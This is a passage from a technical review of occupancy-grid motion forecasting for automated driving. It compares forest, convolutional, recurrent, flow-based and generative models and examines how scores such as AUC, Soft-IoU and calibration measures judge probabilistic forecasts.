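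This is the only experiment in the three papers that compares a forecast with where vehicles actually went. It shows that forests trained on simulated scenes can give sensible results for real vehicles. But the paper shows only one comparison, without an error value or the number of runs. The drivers were also following manoeuvres from the simulation, so the trial barely tests whether the method can predict what drivers will decide for themselves. A match with one outcome also doesn't rule out that the high-probability area was too large, since a grid with a 1 in every cell would match any outcome.

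The input came from the positioning system instead of sensors on the ego vehicle, so errors in detecting other road users or measuring their speed did not affect the result.

### Three architectures, in 2018

Compression had made the input smaller, but the system still needed 6,400 forests for each future moment. In 2018, Nadarajan and colleagues compared this design with two that needed less computation, using 33,280 simulated scenes of two cars and a bicycle at a four-way junction. They trained on 24,280 scenes and tested on 9,000, this time predicting only one second ahead.

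Architecture I was the 2017 design with a larger autoencoder, which compressed the input to 2,000 numbers instead of 500. Architecture II also compressed the output. A second autoencoder learned to represent each predicted grid with 2,000 numbers, so the model needed only 2,000 forests, one for each number. The second half of that autoencoder then expanded the predicted numbers into a full grid.

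Architecture III used a convolutional network instead of forests. Such a network slides small filters across the grid, using the same weights everywhere, so it can apply what it learns in one place elsewhere. Two convolution layers reduced the grid to 20 × 20 cells, a third layer combined information from the whole scene, and two more expanded the result to 80 × 80. The network then assigned a probability level to each cell.

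Nadarajan and colleagues also tested the three designs on more realistic scenes, which they rebuilt in Matlab from YouTube videos of crashes between cars and bicycles. They made 80 scenes and used the ten set at four-way crossings.

| Architecture | Test scenes | Low probabilities | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: 6,400 forests | Simulated | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.028 |
| I: 6,400 forests | Crash videos | 0.058 | 0.035 | 0.029 |
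| II: 2,000 forests | Simulated | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| II: 2,000 forests | Crash videos | 0.080 | 0.076 | 0.052 |
| III: convolutional network | Simulated | 0.150 | 0.145 | 0.078 |
| III: convolutional network | Crash videos | 0.159 | 0.148 | 0.080 |

Architecture I had the smallest errors throughout. Architecture II's were about 1.4 to 2.2 times as large, which suggests that compressing the output lost some useful detail. Architecture III had the largest errors, but it was a small network, so this is not much evidence against convolutional networks in general.

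The comparison of computation is less informative. Nadarajan and colleagues say that Architecture I needs a great deal of computation, II needs less and III needs the least, but they give no running times. They count the forests but leave out the autoencoders' computation. In Architectures I and II, the first autoencoder has layers of 7,000, 5,000 and 2,000 values, so compressing one scene takes about 269 million multiplications before any forest can start.

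Much of that work is avoidable. The 2018 autoencoders used linear layers, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset. Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the trained layers could be merged. Compressing a scene would then take 64 million multiplications and give the same result. Without running times, we cannot tell how much faster Architecture II was, or whether any of the three was fast enough for emergency braking.

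The training scenes also included no road users that were already braking at the start, because their initial lengthwise acceleration was always between 0 and 4 m/s². The motion model allowed for braking later on, but the forests had no training examples of a car that was slowing down at the moment of the forecast. This is a serious omission for a collision-avoidance system, since another driver's braking is often the first sign of trouble.

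### Learning from a model instead of from traffic

Errors on the crash scenes were only slightly higher than on the simulated ones. Nadarajan and colleagues take this as proof that the algorithms can predict how road users will behave. However, the videos supplied only the starting situations. The labels again came from the motion model, even though the videos showed where the cars and bicycles went. A forecast could therefore score perfectly while giving a low probability to the movement that caused the crash.

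The same applies to every error figure in the three papers. Apart from the test-track trial, the experiments measured how closely the learned models imitated the motion model. If the motion model gives a driver a 70% chance of staying in the lane when only half of such drivers do, a forest that imitates it perfectly will also predict 70%. Training on more simulated scenes would bring the forest closer to the motion model but would not correct this error.

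Simulated labels had a practical advantage because the motion model can give a probability for every cell, whereas a recording of real traffic shows only one outcome, with each cell either occupied or free. A learned model can still estimate probabilities from enough such recordings. If similar situations lead to a right turn three times out of ten, predicting a probability of 0.3 for the turn minimizes the squared error. Hoermann, Bach and Dietmayer (2017), in *Dynamic Occupancy Grid Prediction for Urban Autonomous Driving*, took a step in this direction by training a deep network with automatically generated labels.

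## How do deep networks forecast occupancy from recorded driving?

A program can find where the vehicles in a recorded scene were two seconds later just by looking two seconds ahead in the recording. Researchers can therefore train a network on hours of real traffic instead of on an engineer's assumptions about drivers.

### Learning probabilities from zeros and ones

For each cell, the recording gives a label of 1 if a road user covered it at the forecast moment and 0 if none did. The usual way to get probabilities from such labels is to minimise the cross-entropy. This is a penalty of −ln *q* for a cell that was occupied and −ln(1 − *q*) for a cell that was free, where *q* is the predicted probability. Suppose that a cell turns out to be occupied in a fraction *p* of all scenes with the same input. The average penalty and its slope are then

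penalty = −p · ln q − (1 − p) · ln(1 − q)

slope = −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q).

The slope is zero only at *q* = *p*, where the penalty is lowest. If *p* is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.61 for a prediction of 0.3, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.1.

The squared error has its minimum at the same place as the cross-entropy, but it penalizes confident mistakes less. For a cell that turns out to be occupied, predicting 0.001 instead of 0.1 raises the squared error only from 0.81 to 1.00, but triples the cross-entropy from 2.3 to 6.9. Training with the cross-entropy therefore pushes the network harder to get small probabilities right, which a safety system depends on.

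No two real scenes are identical, so the network has to pool similar scenes to estimate probabilities, and the accuracy of those probabilities depends on how well it pools them. Ordinary recordings contain very few crashes, so they provide little evidence about how crashes begin. Because the penalty is a sum over separate cells, the network learns the marginal probability that each cell is occupied, but it isn't trained to learn which cells are occupied together.

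### Forecasting from sensor grids

Hoermann and colleagues at Ulm University forecast occupancy without detecting objects. Their network takes a single dynamic occupancy grid from laser scanners, in which each cell holds evidence that it is occupied, evidence that it is free, and a velocity. The grid measures 901 × 901 cells of 15 centimetres, about 135 metres across. The network predicts occupancy at six moments between 0.5 and 3 seconds ahead.

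About 99.75% of the surroundings that Hoermann and colleagues recorded never moved, so a network could score well by predicting that nothing would change. To prevent this, they wrote a program to separate moving things from static ones in the labels. The program follows each cell's occupancy through the recording. If the occupancy rises and then falls, something has passed through, and the program labels the cell as occupied by a moving object for the time in between. Because the program works on finished recordings, it can use measurements from before and after each moment, which helps it tell a moving car from a wall that is just coming into view.

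These labels require no human effort, but they are occupancy probabilities estimated by the sensor grid rather than clean zeros and ones. Hoermann and colleagues trained the network on them with a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy.

The recordings cover about two and a half hours of traffic, taken from a parked vehicle on a street shared by pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The comparison method moved 900,000 particles forward at constant velocity. Half a second ahead, the network could find up to 98% of the occupied cells, and the particles up to 89%. Even the network's weakest forecast was better than the particles' best. However, most of the occupied cells belonged to things that don't move, and the network found 81% of occupied cells from its static output alone, before predicting any movement.

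Individual examples show more clearly what the network learned about traffic. For an oncoming car that might turn right or go straight, the network predicted two separate areas from one second onwards, while the particles covered only the straight path. It also predicted that a waiting pedestrian might cross when the next car was three seconds away, but not when the car was one second away. In another test, Hoermann and colleagues copied a pedestrian from one recording into another, walking towards the lane. The network then predicted that an approaching car would slow down, although nobody had programmed a rule about giving way.

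*Long-Term Occupancy Grid Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Schreiber, Hoermann and Dietmayer, 2018) replaced the single input grid with a sequence. A recurrent network processes the grids one after another and keeps a memory between them. In this network, called a ConvLSTM, the memory is also a grid, and small filters update it. One part of the network reads five grids covering half a second, and another produces forecasts for 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 seconds ahead. The network performs slightly better than the earlier one with 14.65 million adjustable parameters instead of more than 220 million. Each forecast takes 63 milliseconds on a 2017 graphics card.

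The memory also helps when something disappears from view. Schreiber and colleagues added more recurrent layers at higher resolution, and the network could then still predict a pedestrian's position up to 0.7 seconds after the scanners last detected them.

Schreiber and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cells that were really occupied with the share of occupied cells that the network predicted. The score fell from 88.7% at half a second to 80.9% at two seconds when the test data came from the same two recording positions as the training data. When they trained the network at one position and tested it at the other, the score was 85.8% at half a second and 72.9% at two seconds, which is 3 and 8 percentage points lower. The longer forecast depends more on the layout of the street, and the network had learned only one layout.

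### Why forecasts blur and lose pedestrians

Forecasts from sensor grids blur at longer horizons and tend to lose small moving objects. *FORTE* (2026), a paper on planning for mobile robots, lists both as known faults of ConvLSTM forecasts.

Some of the blur correctly reflects uncertainty about where things will be. If a pedestrian who is half a metre wide could be anywhere along a 4-metre stretch, a cell in the middle of that stretch has only a 12.5% chance of being occupied. A 4.5-metre car with the same uncertainty still has half a metre of road that it will certainly cover. As uncertainty grows, the pedestrian's occupancy probabilities therefore fall below any ordinary threshold long before the car's do, even if the network has predicted both perfectly. In *Predicting Dynamic Map States from Limited Field-of-View Sensor Data* (2026), a study of robot mapping, the predicted maps were accurate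 while obstacles stood still but became much blurrier once they moved.

Adding up the cell values can show whether the forecast has only spread the pedestrian over more cells. The sum is the expected number of covered cells, which should stay about the same as long as the pedestrian remains on the grid. If the sum shrinks, the pedestrian is disappearing from the forecast.

This happens for several reasons. A recurrent network builds each forecast on the one before, so its errors accumulate. Schreiber and colleagues' network also forecasts on a coarse grid of 18 × 18 cells, each 4 metres wide, and recovers the fine detail from the present scene. Finally, in 15-centimetre cells, a car covers about 400 cells and a pedestrian about 11, so getting a pedestrian wrong adds little to the training penalty.

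One remedy is to give occupied cells more weight in training. Schreiber and colleagues multiplied the error by 41 in cells where a moving object was present. This keeps small objects in the forecast, but it changes the meaning of the numbers. If errors in occupied cells count *w* times as much as errors in free ones, the lowest penalty is no longer at *p* but at

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The formula is the same for squared error and cross-entropy. With *w* = 41, the best prediction for a cell with a 10% chance of being occupied is 0.82, and for the pedestrian's 12.5% it is 0.85. Schreiber and colleagues counted a cell as occupied when the prediction was above 0.55, which under this weighting corresponds to a chance of only about 3%. That threshold may be sensible for a cautious warning, but a system that treats the output as a probability will greatly overestimate the danger. If the weight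 is constant, reversing the formula recovers *p*.

### Forecasting from tracked road users and a map

A network can also start from a list of road users that other software has detected and tracked. Mahjourian and colleagues give their network the position, orientation, size, velocity and acceleration of each road user over the past second. They also give it points along the lane markings, kerbs and crossings, and the state of the traffic lights. The network first groups these inputs into one-metre squares, and a convolutional network then produces the forecast. To make the labels, a program draws each tracked vehicle and pedestrian as a rectangle at its later position. Training uses an unweighted cross-entropy loss.

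This input contains things a laser grid doesn't show, such as a red light or a turning lane, but both the input and the labels depend on the detection software. The rectangle detected around a vehicle often changes size slightly from one moment to the next, which adds noise to the training data. Mahjourian and colleagues could tolerate some noise because they had a lot of data. Their main dataset covers more than 500 hours of driving in American cities and has 10.5 million training examples, each with at least 20 moving road users.

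To compare grids with lists of trajectories, the researchers trained MultiPath, a well-known trajectory model, on the same input features as the occupancy network. They took its six most likely trajectories for each vehicle, drew the vehicle's rectangle at each predicted position, blurred it according to the predicted uncertainty and weighted it by the trajectory's probability. The occupancy network's grids matched the recorded traffic better. This favors grids over short lists of trajectories, but the test measured overlap with occupied cells, which only the occupancy network was trained for, so it doesn't show that a planner would do better with the grid.

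### One arrow per cell, pointing backwards

In occupancy flow, the motion vector that Mahjourian and colleagues add to each cell points backwards, to where the contents of the cell were one step earlier:

F_t(x, y) = (x, y)_{t−1} − (x, y)_t.

If arrows point back to where the car came from, each cell needs only one, however many places the car might go. On the road with five cells, the car is certain to be in cell 2 at the first moment, and at the second it is either still there or in cell 3. With forward arrows, cell 2 would need two, each with a probability. With backward arrows, cell 2 at the second moment stores "came from here" and cell 3 stores "came from one cell back".

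MP3, a 2021 planning model by Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, uses forward flow. With three arrows per cell, it outputs nine numbers per cell at each time step, while backward flow needs two. In Mahjourian and colleagues' comparison, backward flow did about as well as forward flow for pedestrians and better for vehicles.

Backward arrows are also limited, because each cell can store only one origin. The less steady driver on the five-cell road reaches cell 4 at the third moment either from cell 3, with probability 0.4, or from cell 2, with probability 0.3. Mahjourian and colleagues train the arrows on the absolute error, which favours the median, so the arrow would point to cell 3 and omit cell 2. The arrow would also omit an origin if two different cars could reach the same cell.

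Even so, the arrows restore some of the information that the occupancy values lose. The two drivers on the five-cell road produce identical occupancy values, but their arrows in cell 3 differ at the third moment. If the first driver's car is in that cell, it has just moved in from cell 2, while the second driver's car was already standing there.

### Following the arrows back to the present

The arrows can also form a chain. Start with the present occupancy, *W*₀, in which every cell under a vehicle holds a 1. For each later moment, every cell copies the value from the place its arrow points to:

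W_t = F_t ∘ W_{t−1}.

On the five-cell road with the steady driver, *W* has a 1 in cell 2 at the first moment, in cells 2 and 3 at the second, and in cells 3 and 4 at the third. *W* marks every cell the car could be in, however unlikely, while the occupancy grid gives the probability that the car is in each cell.

Mahjourian and colleagues multiply the two grids and apply the cross-entropy to the product as an additional penalty, called the flow-trace loss. If one arrow in the chain points to an empty place, *W* drops to zero in every cell that depends on it, and the penalty is large in any of those cells where there really was a vehicle. This trains the network to predict arrows that are consistent with one another over the whole forecast and with the occupancy values.

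The chain can carry a label as well as a 1. If each cell under a vehicle starts with that vehicle's number, the number spreads along the arrows, and every future cell shows which vehicle could be in it. This takes very little computing because each cell looks up only one value per step.

Mahjourian and colleagues trained the network with and without the flow-trace loss, using half a second of history from INTERACTION, a public dataset of difficult traffic situations. In the table, AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if some threshold perfectly separates occupied cells from free ones. Identity recall is the share of occupied cells that the chain assigns to the right vehicle. Each pair of numbers gives the result without the flow-trace loss, then with it.

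| Seconds ahead | AUC | Identity recall | Average arrow error, in cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.938 / 0.939 | 0.899 / 0.950 | 0.44 / 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.853 / 0.860 | 0.800 / 0.886 | 0.53 / 0.63 |
| 1.5 | 0.717 / 0.730 | 0.724 / 0.825 | 0.67 / 0.80 |
| 2.1 | 0.576 / 0.578 | 0.683 / 0.791 | 0.81 / 0.87 |
| 3.0 | 0.366 / 0.369 | 0.635 / 0.751 | 0.95 / 1.00 |

The AUC falls from 0.94 to 0.37 within three seconds. Part of that fall is unavoidable, since some drivers are still undecided. The extra penalty barely changes the AUC, but it raises identity recall at three seconds from 0.64 to 0.75 and makes the individual arrows slightly less accurate. Mahjourian and colleagues suggest that the network has learned smoother movements instead of copying the noise in the detected rectangles, which would explain why the chains improve while the individual arrows get worse.

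Three seconds ahead, the chain still assigns a quarter of the occupied cells to the wrong vehicle or to none. A system that uses it to identify which car poses a danger would often be wrong that far ahead.

The same group trained a separate version for road users whom the sensors have not yet detected.

### Waymo's benchmark

Waymo has turned the task into a public competition, *Occupancy and Flow Prediction*. Teams receive one second of history for all road users and predict the occupancy and backward flow of vehicles at eight future moments, one second apart. Each grid has 256 × 256 cells and covers 80 by 80 metres. Waymo keeps the answers for the test scenes secret, limits how often a team can submit, and averages all scores over the eight seconds.

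Hu, Shao and colleagues (2022), at the Chinese company Horizon Robotics, won the first competition with their model HOPE. In June 2025, a model from the Hungarian company aiMotive ranked first on every measure on the leaderboard that Waymo opened in 2024. *CCLSTM* (Lengyel, 2025) describes this model. Waymo held no formal competition in 2026, according to Waymo's *Challenges*, but the leaderboards remain open, so the ranking can change.

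Lengyel's model is a ConvLSTM, like Schreiber and colleagues' network. It takes ten past grids of occupancy and flow, along with an image of the map and traffic lights, and predicts the future one second at a time. Most of its recent competitors use transformers, which compare every part of a scene with many others and need more computing. Lengyel avoids them so that his model can run on the cheap chips in ordinary cars, and he trained it on a single graphics processor.

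On the validation scenes, the AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.747 when the model predicted all eight moments at once instead of step by step. Enlarging the input area from 100 to 160 metres raised the AUC to 0.790. A car at 50 km/h covers 111 metres in eight seconds, so vehicles can enter the scored area from well outside it.

The table combines Lengyel's test results with those in *STrajNet* (2022), which presents a transformer model and lists the leading entries of 2022. The first two scores are for vehicles visible at the start.

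| Model | AUC | Soft-IoU | Flow error, in cells | Flow-grounded AUC | Flow-grounded Soft-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.803 | 0.235 | 3.67 | 0.839 | 0.633 |
| Look Around | 0.801 | 0.234 | 2.62 | 0.825 | 0.549 |
| STrajNet | 0.751 | 0.482 | 3.59 | 0.777 | 0.555 |
| CCLSTM | 0.815 | 0.532 | 2.68 | 0.820 | 0.626 |

Lengyel claims the best performance in all measures, which is true of the 2024 leaderboard but not of the benchmark's whole history. HOPE still has the highest flow-grounded scores, and Look Around has a slightly smaller flow error. Lengyel left HOPE out of his comparison because Hu and colleagues had trained part of it beforehand. That is fair when comparing designs, but it doesn't make HOPE's forecasts any worse. The flow-grounded AUC has not improved in three years, while the AUC for visible vehicles has risen by 0.012. Models with similar AUC differ widely in Soft-IoU,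 partly because the two scores treat probabilities differently.

The flow-grounded scores are also less demanding than they look. Mahjourian and colleagues start their chain from the present, but the benchmark restarts it at every step from the vehicles' true positions. To score the forecast for eight seconds ahead, it takes the real occupancy at seven seconds, moves it with the predicted arrows and keeps the predicted occupancy only where the two agree. A car on the road would not know the real occupancy seven seconds ahead. This probably explains why all four models in the table score higher on the combined test than on occupancy alone.

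Lengyel, too, gives occupied cells more weight. A stationary vehicle's cells count twice as much as free ones, and the weight rises with speed because most vehicles in the data are standing still. For a car at 36 km/h, which moves 32 cells in a second, the weight is 5.2. By the formula above, if such a car has a 0.3 probability of occupying a cell, the prediction is about 0.69. Hu and colleagues used focal loss, which gives less weight to cells that are already easy to predict. This also shifts the best prediction away from the true probability, so neither of these leading models was trained to output plain probabilities.

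### Combining known vehicles with everything else

Networks that start from tracked road users depend on software to recognise those road users first. A network that works on sensor grids can react to anything that moves, but it does not model how cars specifically behave. Asghar, Rummelhard and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches in *Integrating Specialized and Generic Agent Motion Prediction with Dynamic Occupancy Grid Maps*. Their network takes two grids, neither of which contains a road map: a dynamic grid from laser measurements, and a grid made with the help of camera images that gives the probability of a vehicle in each cell.

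The network uses three such inputs covering one second to predict three things at half-second steps up to 2.5 seconds ahead: the occupancy of vehicles, the occupancy of anything static, moving or unknown, and the backward flow. The grid covers 60 by 60 metres in 25-centimetre cells. The whole process, including preparing the input, takes 80 milliseconds on one graphics processor, so it can run ten times a second. The time doesn't grow with the number of road users.

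Asghar and colleagues use a network to predict each future occupancy grid directly. They also compute the grid by moving the present occupancy along motion vectors that the network predicts. This second method can't make an object fade because it copies existing values instead of estimating new ones.

This made a clear difference for pedestrians, which the network has to handle without identifying labels. In the directly predicted grids, the share of moving pedestrians' cells that the network found soon fell to zero. The moved grids kept considerably more of them, and training the arrows on unlabelled moving objects raised the share from under 2% to 18%, averaged over the forecast. The network still misses more than four fifths of these cells, so it isn't ready to protect pedestrians by itself.

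For vehicles, the two methods involve a trade-off. On nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Singapore and the United States, direct prediction found 56% of the cells that moving vehicles later occupied, and the moved grids found 66%. But the overlap between predicted and actual occupancy for all vehicles was only 27% with the moved grids, compared with 47% for direct prediction, because the moved grids also mark many places where no vehicle went. Asghar and colleagues attribute this partly to occupancy that sometimes stays behind at old positions. The network also assigns movement to parked cars, and some of the predicted movements are physically impossible.

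They compared their network with two general video-prediction networks, PredNet and PredRNN. Theirs was best at finding moving vehicles and had about half the flow error of the one competitor that predicts flow. PredNet had a higher Soft-IoU than their network (0.44 against 0.37), but by the same soft count it found only 18% of the cells occupied by moving vehicles, compared with 54% for theirs. Parked cars make up much of the vehicle occupancy, so a network can get a good overall score while missing most of the moving vehicles.

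*V2X-WAM* (2026), a driving model that also plans, mixes the results of both methods too. It learns a separate mixing weight for each forecast moment, so it can rely on moved occupancy for objects already present and on direct prediction for new ones.

### Sampling whole futures

A generative model produces complete possible futures, called samples, one at a time, instead of a probability for each cell. In each sample, the car either turns or goes straight, and its cells are occupied or empty together. The share of samples in which a cell is occupied gives its probability. The samples also preserve the links between cells and between moments, so they could show the difference between the two drivers on the five-cell road.

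Asghar and colleagues' network contains a small random component, and each draw from it produces one possible future. In their tests, however, they always used the component's average value, so they evaluated only one forecast per scene.

Most recent generative forecasters use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic scene remains. This can produce sharp forecasts, but each step takes time, and *FORTE* warns that the delay may be too long for a robot. *FreeOcc* (2026) uses flow matching, a related method in which a network learns to move random noise towards realistic data. The "flow" here does not refer to the motion vectors of road users.

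On nuScenes, *FreeOcc* compares predicted laser points with measured ones near the vehicle. At the second of six forecast steps, its error was 0.41 metres, slightly worse than the 0.36 metres of Copilot4D, an earlier forecaster. By the sixth step, FreeOcc had the lower error, 0.47 metres compared with 0.58. *FloCOS* (2026) applies flow matching to a different output, a compact region that should contain one chosen vehicle at every moment.

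The usual tests compare one forecast with one recording, which puts generative models at a disadvantage. If 30% of drivers turn and 70% go straight, a model that samples these futures in the right proportions matches the recording in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A model that always predicts "straight" scores higher, at 70%, even though it misses every turn.

### Forecasts in three dimensions

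Much of the newest work also divides the space above the road into layers, and usually predicts what each small cube, or voxel, contains: a car, a pedestrian, a building, the road surface or nothing. Papers often call these forecasts "4D", counting time as the fourth dimension. In this area, "occupancy prediction" often means estimating the present scene from camera images. *UniOcc* (2025), a benchmark that covers both tasks, uses "forecasting" for the future. In its tests, adding motion vectors to the inputs and outputs of an existing 3D forecaster improved the forecasts on both nuScenes and Waymo data, in line with the results for flat grids.

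*InfraWorld* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) forecasts traffic using fixed roadside sensors. Its grid for each moment has 320 × 320 × 16 voxels, or about 1.6 million, each 40 centimetres wide. The model predicts the next three seconds from the previous two, and a forecast takes 119 milliseconds on a high-end graphics card.

In such a view, only a few small areas change much from one moment to the next. InfraWorld therefore keeps one compressed description of the whole scene and adds a limited number of memories in places where there was recent movement. At each step it updates these memories and uses them to correct the nearby parts of the scene. The average score for road users was 39.6% with these memories and a component that combines recent changes with longer trends, and 30.9% without either.

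That score is the overlap between predicted and actual voxels divided by their union, averaged over the classes of road users. The table shows how it falls with time. I²-World is the strongest earlier model in the comparison.

| Model | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I²-World | 33.3% | 29.7% | 28.7% |
| InfraWorld | 46.0% | 38.1% | 34.6% |

For static surroundings, both models and an older competitor scored about 97%, so that part of the task no longer separates good models from weaker ones. InfraWorld also led on nuScenes, which is recorded from a moving car, averaging 42.3% over the three seconds, compared with 39.7% for I²-World and 27.1% for DOME, a diffusion model. These scores compare a single predicted class per voxel with the recording, so they don't measure whether the models give sensible probabilities.

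For all of these figures, the model received the correct occupancy for the past two seconds. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with occupancy estimated from camera images, InfraWorld's average for road users dropped from 39.6% to 21.2% on the roadside data, and its average on nuScenes dropped from 42.3% to 18.6%. Errors in the estimated occupancy lowered the roadside average by about 18 percentage points, twice InfraWorld's lead over I²-World.

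## How can a forecast of probabilities be checked?

Suppose a forecast gives a cell a 0.3 probability of being occupied in two seconds. Two seconds later, the cell is either occupied or empty, and neither outcome proves the forecast wrong. Researchers can't replay the scene a hundred times to count how often the cell is occupied, so they have to judge a model on many different scenes together. The result depends on how they score the forecasts.

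Forecasts are harder to check when most of the grid is free space. On a grid of 6,400 cells where one car covers 36, a forecast of zero probability everywhere is right in 99.4% of cells. Averaging over all cells therefore makes every model look better than it is. Nadarajan and Botsch tried to avoid this problem with their error measure.

### Cross-entropy, AUC and Soft-IoU

The cross-entropy that networks minimise in training can also serve as a test score. If *q* is the forecast probability that a cell is occupied, the penalty is −ln *q* when the cell is occupied and −ln(1 − *q*) when it is free. The score is the average penalty over all cells. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, because the true probabilities get the lowest average penalty. Gneiting and Raftery developed the theory of such scores, and *DD-MDN* (2026) and *AeroCast* (2026) apply it to forecasts of how people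 and flying obstacles move.

A cross-entropy of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing what a simple forecast scores on the same scenes. If 1% of cells are occupied, a forecast of 0.01 for every cell has a cross-entropy of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5 everywhere, though neither forecast contains any information about where the traffic will be.

AUC ignores free cells that the forecast gets right. The tester picks a threshold, treats every cell above it as "predicted occupied", and calculates

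precision = correctly predicted cells / all cells predicted occupied

recall = correctly predicted cells / all cells that were occupied.

Lowering the threshold from 1 to 0 raises recall and usually lowers precision. AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. An uninformative forecast, which ranks the cells at random, scores only about 0.01 if 1% of them are occupied.

However, AUC depends almost entirely on how the cells are ordered by predicted probability. If a model divides all its probabilities by ten, the order and the area stay the same. In practice the area may shift a little, because Mahjourian and colleagues and others use a fixed set of evenly spaced thresholds. But a system that brakes at a probability of 0.2 would ignore a cell with a true probability of 0.9, because the divided forecast shows 0.09.

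Soft-IoU does take the size of the probabilities into account. It divides the overlap of forecast and reality by their union. With *o* = 1 for a cell that was occupied, *o* = 0 for one that was free, and *q* for the predicted probability,

Soft-IoU = Σ o·q / Σ (o + q − o·q).

In the earlier grid with one car, suppose the forecast gives a probability of 1 to the car's 36 cells and 0.01 to all the others. AUC is a perfect 1, because every occupied cell has a higher probability than every free one. But Soft-IoU is only 0.36, because the small probabilities in the 6,364 free cells add about 64 to the union. This may partly explain why HOPE had a high AUC but a low Soft-IoU on Waymo's benchmark.

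### A score that rewards leaving out a possible future

Soft-IoU has a more serious problem when the future is uncertain. Suppose a car will go to cell A with probability 0.7 and to cell B with probability 0.3, so the truthful forecast is (0.7, 0.3). If the car goes to A, the overlap is 0.7 and the union is 1 + 0.3, so the score is 0.7 / 1.3 = 0.54. If it goes to B, the overlap is 0.3 and the union is 0.7 + 1, so the score is 0.3 / 1.7 = 0.18. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.18 = 0.43.

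A forecast of (1, 0) scores 1 if the car goes to A and 0 if it goes to B, so its expected score is 0.70. The table compares the forecasts, with the cross-entropy and the squared error summed over both cells.

| Forecast for A and B | Soft-IoU (higher is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.78 | 0.59 |
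| 1 and 0 | 0.70 | infinite | 0.60 |

Soft-IoU gives the model a better score for deleting the less likely future. If B lies in the ego vehicle's path, that future is the most important one for a braking system to account for. Cross-entropy's penalty for the same deletion has no upper limit, while squared error's is mild. AUC doesn't change if the model lowers B's probability from 0.3 to 0.05, because B still ranks above the cells that are always free. It does fall if the model lowers B's probability to exactly 0, because B then ties with those cells.

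The same thing happens in a scene with many road users. Raising *q* a little in a cell with true probability *p* increases the expected overlap in proportion to *p* and the expected union in proportion to 1 − *p*. If the forecast already scores *s*, this helps only when *p*/(1 − *p*) is greater than *s*, or

p > s / (1 + s).

To get the best Soft-IoU, a model should therefore put a 1 in every cell above this limit and a 0 in every cell below it. For a score of 0.53, which CCLSTM reached on Waymo's benchmark, the limit is 0.35. This rule is approximate and works best for crowded scenes, but it means that a team can raise its score by assigning zero probability to most futures with less than about a one-in-three chance.

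Some experimental support comes from medical imaging, where researchers often train networks to outline organs or tumours using soft Dice, a close relative of Soft-IoU. *Noisy Image Segmentation With Soft-Dice* (2023) cites a proof that training on soft Dice generally doesn't produce the probability for each pixel when the labels are uncertain. In *Theoretical analysis and experimental validation of volume bias* (2022), soft Dice led to nearly all-or-nothing maps that could get the total volume wrong, whereas the pixel values from cross-entropy training added up to the right volume. On a road, the equivalent of total volume is the expected number of covered cells.

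Asghar and colleagues also object that overlap scores penalise a forecast for including several feasible futures, and they report recall as well. Recall does not penalise a forecast for predicting too much occupancy, so a forecast that gives every cell a probability of 1 has perfect recall.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

A safety system that acts on a probability of 0.3 needs to know whether such cells really are occupied 30% of the time. A forecast is calibrated if this holds for every probability *p* it gives:

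P(occupied | forecast = p) = p.

The usual way to check calibration is with a reliability diagram, which *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) credits to Murphy and Winkler (1977). The tester sorts cells from many scenes into bins by predicted probability, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. For each bin, the diagram plots the share of cells that turned out to be occupied against the average prediction. If the two match, the point lies on the diagonal and the forecast is calibrated for that bin. If cells with an average prediction of 0.3 were occupied 45% of the time, the point lies above the diagonal and the forecast is too low.

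The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. If bin *b* holds *n* of the *N* cells, with an average prediction *p̄* and an occupied share *f*, then

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |f_b − p̄_b|.

Free space also distorts the ECE. Suppose 99% of cells correctly get a probability of 0, and the other 1% get 0.3 when the true figure is 0.6. The ECE is only 0.003, although every probability that matters is half what it should be. A histogram of the number of cases in each bin shows this imbalance, and *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends including one alongside the diagram.

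Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. The forecast of 0.01 for every cell is perfectly calibrated if 1% of cells are occupied. A good forecast also has to separate cells likely to be occupied from unlikely ones, which AUC measures. The diagram also covers each cell separately, so it can't distinguish the two drivers on the five-cell road.

A reliability diagram can look far more precise than it is, because neighbouring cells are not independent. In a grid of 15-centimetre cells, a car covers about 400 cells, which are occupied or free together. Suppose the bin at 0.3 holds 10,000 cells. Chance alone would move the observed share of occupied cells by about half a percentage point if the cells were independent, but by about 9 points if they belonged to 25 cars. Successive forecasts of the same scene also repeat much of the same information. Resampling whole scenes instead of individual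 cells therefore gives a fair margin of error.

A bin from 0 to 0.1 is too coarse for checking forecasts of rare, dangerous cases, because it mixes cells at 0.001 with cells at 0.09, a ninetyfold difference in risk. *Beyond the Cube* (2026), a study of collisions between pieces of space debris, handles this with bins that widen by a constant factor, and measures the factor by which predictions are too high or too low. Checking small probabilities also takes a lot of data. Even if none of the cases in a bin turns out to be occupied, it takes about 3,000 independent cases to show with 95% confidence that the true probability is below 0.001.

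Near-collisions need their own diagram because ordinary traffic can hide the model's errors in these cases. Suppose a model predicts a 0.3 probability of occupancy in 10,000 cases. The space turns out to be occupied in 28.4% of the 9,500 ordinary cases and 60% of the 500 cases where two vehicles are closing fast. The overall share is 30%, so the model looks perfectly calibrated even though its forecast for the dangerous cases is half what it should be. Testers have to select these cases using what was known at the time of the forecast, such as distance and closing speed. If they picked scenes that ended in a near-crash, even a perfect forecast would look too low.

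### What calibration tests have found

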